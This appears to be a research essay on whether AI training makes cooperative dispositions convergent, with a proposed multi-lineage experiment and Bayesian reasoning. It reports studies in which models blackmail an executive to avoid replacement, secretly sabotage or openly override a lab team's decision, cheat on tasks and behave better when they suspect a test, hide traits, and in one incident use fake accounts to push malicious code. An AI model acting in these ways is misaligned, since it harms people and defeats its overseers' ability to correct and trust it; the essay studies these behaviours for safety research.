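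Models that write similarly don't always act similarly. When Wang and colleagues let models write about anything they liked, a separate model labelled 84 per cent of the essays "contemplative". When they gave the models free time with a computer and web access, some drew mathematical patterns and another read astronomy news.

### Misconduct

Behaviour under pressure is closer to what we want to know. In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* tested 16 models, each managing email at a fictional company with instructions to serve American interests. The model learned that an executive was about to replace it with a system that had different goals, and that he was having an affair. The researchers wrote the scenario so that blackmail would seem the only way to prevent the replacement.

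| Developer | Models | Lowest blackmail rate | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 10% | 96% | 68% |
| OpenAI | 3 | 15% | 80% | 54% |
| Google | 2 | 95% | 96% | 96% |
| xAI | 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Meta | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 16 models averaged 62 per cent, but few were close to that. Twelve blackmailed the executive more than half the time, and the other four did so 15 per cent of the time or less. The rates also depended on the wording of the instructions. Meta's model never blackmailed him in the main test, but did so 12 per cent of the time after a small addition to the instructions.

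Some newer models misbehave much less often in such scenarios. *From 8B to Frontier* tested 22 models from nine developers on blackmail, espionage and murder. Recent OpenAI and Anthropic models misbehaved at most 1 per cent of the time under every set of instructions, even when told that nobody would review their actions. DeepSeek V3.2 reached 100 per cent in the murder scenario.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested a different situation, in which an AI working in a laboratory has objected to an experiment but the team has decided to go ahead. They ran it 20 times with each of 12 models. The AI secretly interfered with the experiment in 12 of the 240 runs, or 5 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in 11 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one. Gemini 3.5 Flash, from the same developer as Gemini 3.1 Pro, never did. Much more often, the AI interfered without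 permission but told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of its 20 runs, and the later Opus 4.8 in five.

Lynch and colleagues warn against using these numbers to rank models. They developed the scenario partly by trying versions on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and other models might have misbehaved in a version developed on them. Also, a model that never interfered secretly in 20 runs could have a true rate as high as 14 per cent. Still, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs, and chance can't explain so large a difference from the other models in this scenario.

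### Shared ancestry

Separately evolved eyes share some inherited parts, and AI models from different developers share far more. All large language models learn from text on the web, much of it the same. The web also contains a growing amount of writing by earlier models, so a new model can learn how a chatbot typically talks before its developer trains it to be one. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data sources and text written by other models as possible reasons for the similar answers, but they could not check because developers keep training details private.

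Developers also use *distillation*, training one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher). In 2025, for example, DeepSeek released versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama that it had trained on the output of its own model R1. Such a model descends from two companies' models, but its name may identify only one of them.

People and ideas move between companies too. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and nearly every developer uses the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017. Developers have also copied one another's training methods, such as rewarding answers that human raters prefer.

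These methods complicate the comparison with biology. If two developers reward the same behaviour and both models acquire it, that is convergence. But if one developer copied the method from the other, we can't infer from the result whether a developer working alone would have chosen to reward that behaviour.

### Subliminal learning

A model can even pick up a trait from another model's text when the text has nothing to do with that trait. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats, have it continue lists of numbers, and then train a student model on those numbers. The student sometimes expresses a fondness for cats as well, and may begin an answer with "Purrfect!"

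The effect occurs mainly when teacher and student started from the same weights. A short calculation suggests why, at least for a teacher that acquired its trait through a little extra training. Let d be the small change that this training made to the teacher's weights, and let J be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If we train the student to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction JᵀJd. To see whether this is towards the teacher, we multiply it by d:

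dᵀ(JᵀJd) = |Jd|²

A square can't be negative, so the first small step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. The calculation doesn't apply if the two models began with unrelated weights, because the difference between them isn't small.

Researchers have found subliminal learning in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models, and small versions of Qwen and Gemma. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. Whatever its cause, subliminal learning is more likely to explain resemblances within one developer's family of models than between different developers' models, which usually start from different weights. In ordinary distillation, a student can learn a trait from any teacher whose answers display it, even if the two started from different weights.

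### How many independent lineages are there?

The comparisons of preferences and misconduct above each cover between six and ten developers, so ten is a generous estimate of how many separate lineages they include. Testing more models from the same developers doesn't add lineages, just as counting more species of mammals doesn't add origins of legs. If we required lineages to have separate training text and different architectures, there might be only one.

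We can estimate how much the overlap matters. If n lineages are equally related, and shared ancestry gives the results of any two a correlation of ρ, their average is about as informative as the average of this many independent lineages:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten lineages with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 3.6 independent cases. With a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to 1.8. Nobody knows the real correlation, and it probably differs by trait. But if all ten developers' models turned out to be honest, for instance, we might have the equivalent of two to four independent cases rather than ten.

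### Differences despite shared ancestry

Shared ancestry can explain why models are alike, but it makes large differences between them more surprising. The 16 models in the blackmail test had learned from similar text and would normally refuse harmful requests. If that kind of training reliably produced a disposition not to harm people, their blackmail rates should all have been low. Instead they ranged from 0 to 96 per cent, and from 10 to 96 per cent among Anthropic's models alone. This is good evidence that training methods at the time did not make such a disposition strongly convergent.

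This evidence isn't conclusive, because a convergent trait only has to recur under similar selection, and the models' training was similar but not the same. Developers change their methods from one model to the next, and we can't tell from outside how much those changes affected the results. Some of the less capable models may also have had low rates because they didn't notice they could use the affair, in which case the test partly measured ability.

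The low rates of recent OpenAI and Anthropic models might show that different developers can produce the same good behaviour once they select for it. But the blackmail scenario was well known by then, and training against similar scenarios may have taught the models something narrower than a cooperative disposition. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, misbehaved at most 1 per cent of the time in the blackmail, espionage and murder scenarios, yet in the laboratory it overrode its team's decision in more than half of its runs, though it told them each time.

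## What evidence would show that training makes cooperation convergent?

We can't work out from released models alone whether training made them cooperative, because developers change many things at once and publish few of the details. An experiment could change one thing at a time. It would need a hypothesis that could turn out to be false, such as this one:

*When training rewards a model for reporting its own mistakes, at least 90 per cent of training runs, from any starting model, produce a model that also reports mistakes where hiding them would pay and seem to go unnoticed. Without that reward, most runs do not.*

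By contrast, nobody could refute the claim that good training produces cooperative models, because any uncooperative model would count as badly trained. Reporting mistakes is one part of a cooperative disposition, and it is convenient to study because experimenters can plant mistakes in accounts the model has supposedly prepared. They then know what an honest model would report.

### Several starting points and several runs

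Xie and colleagues evolved several proteins, each several times, to separate chance from contingency, and the same plan would work here. Suppose the experimenters have six base models, networks trained only to predict text. They keep one copy of each as it is and train another to hide mistakes. They then train each of these 12 starting models at four levels of pressure, with five runs per level that differ only in random seed, for a total of 240 runs.

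At the lowest level, the models do the same bookkeeping for the same number of steps, but get nothing for reporting a mistake. At the other levels, a true report earns a small, medium or large reward, and an invented one loses points. The experimenters then test every model in unfamiliar settings, such as running a laboratory or negotiating a contract, where hiding a mistake would help it reach its assigned goal. They count every run, including those that go badly, because discarding bad runs, as a developer might sensibly do before a release, would hide the failures.

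| Comparison | Supports the hypothesis | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Five runs from one starting model | Nearly all report mistakes | Some do and some don't |
| Six base models | All have similar rates | Rates depend on the base model |
| Copies trained to hide mistakes | They catch up with the others as the reward grows | They go on hiding mistakes, perhaps only in some settings |
| No reward for reporting | Most runs hide mistakes | Most runs report them anyway |
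| Unfamiliar settings | Reporting carries over | Reporting stops outside bookkeeping |

If models from most training runs reported mistakes even without the reward, that would be good news about those models, but the reward wouldn't be the cause. They might have learned the habit from the text they were trained on.

Suppose that half of the runs at some level succeed. If about half succeed from every base model, the outcome is largely due to chance. But if all the runs from three base models succeed and all those from the other three fail, a developer could get reliable results by choosing one of the first three.

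### Why strong pressure might not overcome a bad start

We might expect a large enough reward to produce the same result from any starting point, but this fails if two motives earn the same reward. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse an idealised model that behaves like a weighted mixture of fixed policies, where training changes only the weights. If two policies both earn the highest reward, r, their weights change as follows:

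rate of change of ln(w₁/w₂) = (w₁ − w₂) × (r − R)

Here R is the average reward of the whole mixture. While any worse policy remains, R is less than r, so whichever of the two best policies began with more weight keeps increasing its lead.

Suppose a model starts with 30 per cent of its weight on honestly reporting mistakes, 10 per cent on reporting them only when somebody might check, and 60 per cent on hiding them. The first two policies earn 1 point and the third earns nothing. By the time hiding mistakes has fallen to 1 per cent, honest reporting has about 95 per cent and reporting under observation has about 4 per cent. If we swap the first two starting weights, reporting under observation ends up with about 95 per cent instead. Training a real network can also change the policies themselves, so this example is only a reason to expect that starting points could matter.

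*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) studied why language models give such similar answers to open-ended requests. Later training strengthened patterns that fitted what the base model already tended to write, but the models failed to learn patterns that didn't fit. If dispositions work the same way, a reward could make cooperation common only in models that already had some tendency to cooperate.

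### Counting independent successes

Suppose a lineage has a 0.9 probability of becoming cooperative if the pressure makes cooperation convergent, and 0.5 if the outcome depends on the lineage's history. Each cooperative lineage then favours convergence by a factor of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Six independent cooperative lineages favour it by 1.8^6, or about 34 to 1. But if all six got the trait from one ancestor, they may count as only one, and the ratio may be as low as 1.8 to 1. Someone who was initially 20 per cent confident of convergence would end up 89 per cent confident in the first case and 31 per cent in the second.

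An uncooperative lineage changes the ratio more than a cooperative one does. Each uncooperative lineage multiplies the ratio by 0.1/0.5, or one-fifth, so five cooperative lineages and one uncooperative one favour convergence by only 3.8 to 1. Four cooperative lineages and two uncooperative ones favour contingency by 2.4 to 1.

Repeated runs don't solve the problem of shared ancestry. If we train each of six base models five times and all 30 runs are cooperative, the ratio is still 34 to 1 when the alternative to convergence is that the base model determines what all its runs do, because the five runs from each base model then count as one. Treating all 30 runs as independent would give a ratio of 1.8^30, or about 45 million to 1, which would be right if the only alternative were a separate coin flip for each run.

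The base models should therefore be as independent as possible. Existing models share much of their training text, so the experimenters would probably have to train new ones, perhaps on text in different languages or from before chatbots were common. The new models couldn't be completely independent, because all human writers have much in common. However, developers will presumably keep using human text, so a result that held only for models trained on it would still be useful.

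### Will cooperation generalise?

Training can reward a model only for what it does in training, so the hypothesis also depends on how the model behaves elsewhere. The same problem arises in evolution, as Frank (2026) explains in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*. An animal's nervous system might recognise the exact outline of a rattlesnake, or it might recognise snakes in general. Where rattlesnakes are the only snakes, both work equally well, so selection favours neither. They lead to different behaviour only when the animal meets another kind of snake.

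Frank uses machine learning to explain why selection often finds the general solution anyway. As networks get larger, their error on new examples first falls, then rises until they have just enough adjustable numbers to fit the training data, and then falls again. At the peak, the network has essentially only one way to fit the data, and that way also fits every coincidence in them. A much larger network has many ways to fit the data, and training tends to find simple ones. The spare capacity also helps the network separate real patterns from coincidences.

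Frank infers that organisms with more complex gene regulation should find more general solutions, so yeast should generalise better than bacteria, and animals better than yeast. The article contains no new data to test this.

Even if large networks find general solutions, those solutions needn't be cooperative. "Report your mistakes" and "do whatever scores highest" are both general rules, and they could produce the same behavior throughout training.

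In Frank's account, though, if past environments varied mostly in one respect, selection leaves organisms poorly prepared for variation in others. AI training has a similar gap, because the reward always comes from some sort of check. A model can read a story in which nobody is checking, but it never gets a reward for an answer that really went unchecked.

Varying the training might help to narrow the gap. *How Evolution Learns to Generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2015) shows that conditions like those that reduce overfitting in machine learning also help natural selection to produce forms of development that suit new environments. The experimenters could vary the industry, the size of the mistake, who it would hurt and how likely it seems to be noticed, and leave some combinations out of training to use in the tests.

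### Models that suspect a test

A model that reports mistakes only when it suspects a test would look cooperative in most tests. Suppose such a model recognises 95 per cent of tests and misbehaves in half of the others. It then has a 97.5 per cent chance of passing each test, and about an 8 per cent chance of passing 100 in a row. If a truly cooperative model always passes, a perfect score favours real cooperation by about 12.6 to 1. But if the first model recognises 99.9 per cent of tests, it has a 95 per cent chance of passing all 100, and the ratio falls to about 1.05 to 1.

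Models often recognise tests and usually don't mention it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Its predecessor identified tests 72 per cent of the time and disclosed this in 11 per cent of interactions. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* warned that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

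Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. In 43 per cent of the transcripts from one set of tests, a judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figure for three earlier models was between 32 and 36 per cent. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that these numbers don't show how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. A model could suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would, which is called *evaluation invariance*.

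One can measure invariance by telling a model that it is being tested and seeing whether its behaviour changes. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with a task on which models tend to cheat, adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. The line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. These results are tentative and come from a single task, but they agree with earlier work described by Hobbhahn (2025) in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, in which removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour and adding that awareness reduced it.

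The experiment on mistakes could include the same comparison at every level of pressure. Suppose a larger reward raised reporting from 50 to 95 per cent among models told they were in a test, but only from 50 to 60 per cent among the others. The models would then have learned mostly how to behave in tests.

Bad behaviour in a suspected test can be more informative than good behaviour. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people uninvolved in the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to press a software developer into approving malicious code.

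Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran simulated versions of the incident. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other developers' models, and recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says in its reasoning that the situation is simulated.

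Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models realising they were in a test. An experiment that varied only whether the models believed they were being tested could help settle this, but experimenters would need to control that belief reliably, and a model may not believe what they tell it.

### Looking inside the models

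Experimenters could also look for the cause of the behaviour inside each network. They might find activity that appears when the model notices a mistake nobody else knows about, suppress it, and see whether the model stops reporting such mistakes. They could then suppress activity connected with being graded. If the reports stopped only when the grading activity was suppressed, the model was probably reporting mistakes because it expected a grade.

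If the same mechanism turned up in all six lineages, we would have more reason to expect them to behave alike in untested situations. Different mechanisms wouldn't refute the hypothesis, since evolution often repeats a function without repeating the mechanism. But models with different mechanisms might respond differently to later training.

There is no established way to recognise a whole disposition inside a network, but internal evidence can still add to what we learn from behaviour. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that internal analysis indicates the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. Someone who saw only the actions might have thought the model didn't know.

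### Removing the reward and improving the model

A cooperative disposition has to last, but a convergent trait can disappear once selection for it stops. The experimenters should therefore keep training the successful models on unrelated tasks, with no reward for reporting mistakes, and then test them again.

The evidence so far suggests that much of the effect could disappear. Huang (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that further training can reverse a model's alignment training, but the model then relearns the behaviour faster than before, so the original training left some trace even when it no longer affected behaviour. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a finding by Ji and colleagues that behaviour learned in the first stage of training, from large amounts of text, is far more robust than behaviour learned later. The experiment could test this by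 introducing the pressure at different stages.

More capable models may also have different incentives. If a model is likely enough to get caught hiding a mistake, it does better by being honest, whatever its motives, as with punishment among animals. A more capable model that would seldom get caught might do better by hiding it, so honesty would be evidence of a cooperative disposition only in the more capable model.

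The experimenters could repeat the study with models of several sizes and see whether the results change smoothly. This wouldn't rule out a sudden change in a model larger than any they tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists that possibility among the limitations of its own safety assessment.

### Could a theorem replace the experiment?

A mathematical proof might cover models that nobody has built yet. Wentworth (2021), in *Selection Theorems*, proposed a research programme on what selection implies about the structure of agents, including what kind of thing their goals are and how they represent the world. A selection theorem would establish a property of the agents that selection produces in a wide range of environments.

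Some older results come close to this, showing for example that an agent whose choices don't fit a certain pattern would do strictly better with some other strategy. *Selection Theorems* notes that these results aren't directly about selection. They give us reason to expect selection to favour the better strategy, other things equal, but selection still has to reach it.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a stronger result about agents with low average *regret*, the gap between an agent's score and the best possible one. Such agents must have a model of the world and a form of memory that works like a set of beliefs. If their tasks come from a mixture of different conditions, they also need lasting internal variables that track which conditions apply. Roughly, this is because some tasks require this information, so an agent without it would score too low.

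It is harder to prove anything similar about cooperation. For any cooperative model, we can imagine another that behaves identically in every training situation but exploits people in one situation that training never included. Both get the same training score, so no theorem that assumes only a high score can exclude the second model.

A proof would need a further premise, such as one about which of the equally successful models training tends to find, or that the training situations are a random sample of those the model will meet in use. With the second premise, a high score would limit how often the model misbehaves, but it wouldn't rule out a rare disaster. Nayebi's theorems concern what capable agents have to know and remember, not whether they have cooperative aims, and nobody seems to have proved a selection theorem for cooperation.

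### How much of the experiment exists?

The closest existing experiment varied the starting point. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four base models with 6.9 billion weights each on nearly the same text. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from text that included about 1 per cent synthetic documents, which showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well in them for the other. The researchers then gave each model thousands of situations and asked it to choose between two actions, one of which was uncooperative but would help an AI achieve many possible goals, for example by avoiding shutdown.

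Before further training, the model trained on ordinary text chose the uncooperative action 45 per cent of the time. The rate was 31 per cent for the model trained on text with discussion of AI removed, 51 per cent for the one given the bad examples and 9 per cent for the one given the good examples. All four models then went through identical later training. With an added instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the uncooperative action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model given the good examples.

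If the later training had made cooperation strongly convergent, we would expect the four models to have ended up closer together. But the training wasn't well aimed at this trait, because its safety examples mostly concerned harmful requests from users, while the test covered behaviour such as deception and seeking power. The model with bad examples ended up better than the one with ordinary text, though it had started out slightly worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more bad behaviour early on may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. The error bars cover different wordings of the questions, not repeated training runs, so we can't tell how much of each difference was luck.

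Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared how models trained with different random seeds predict the next word. The models' predictions first became more alike, then diverged sharply. They then slowly converged again in larger models, faster as size increased, but never in smaller ones. Models of all sizes agreed less reliably about rare words than about common ones. Situations where someone could gain by hiding a mistake are also fairly rare in ordinary text, so models that agree on typical text may not agree on those situations.

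More work exists on recovery from bad starts. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven methods that encourage a model to give similar answers to related questions to 108 models deliberately trained to misbehave. This generally reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, but increased sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Because the same training pressure can correct one fault and worsen another, the proposed experiment would need to start with models that are uncooperative in several different ways.

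Models can also appear to have recovered when they have not. *Conditional misalignment* describes models that learned to write insecure code and were then trained on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. They could then pass the standard tests, but still misbehaved when a question contained cues from the code training. Mixing the good and bad examples had a similar effect. With 20 per cent insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of ordinary questions, but to 22 per cent when it was told to format its answer as program text. Tests in unfamiliar settings alone would miss this, so copies that had learned to hide mistakes should also be tested in settings that resemble their original bad training.

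Together, these studies cover different starting points, repeated runs, bad starts and some further training. Nobody seems to have run one experiment that trains several base models on separate text, repeats the runs, includes a control arm without the pressure, and checks whether the same mechanism recurs. For small models, cost is not the main obstacle. Each of Tice and colleagues' base models took about 20,000 hours on an H100 AI chip. At $2 an hour, six such models would cost about $240,000 before the later training. The same experiment on the most capable models would cost far more, and only their developers could run it.
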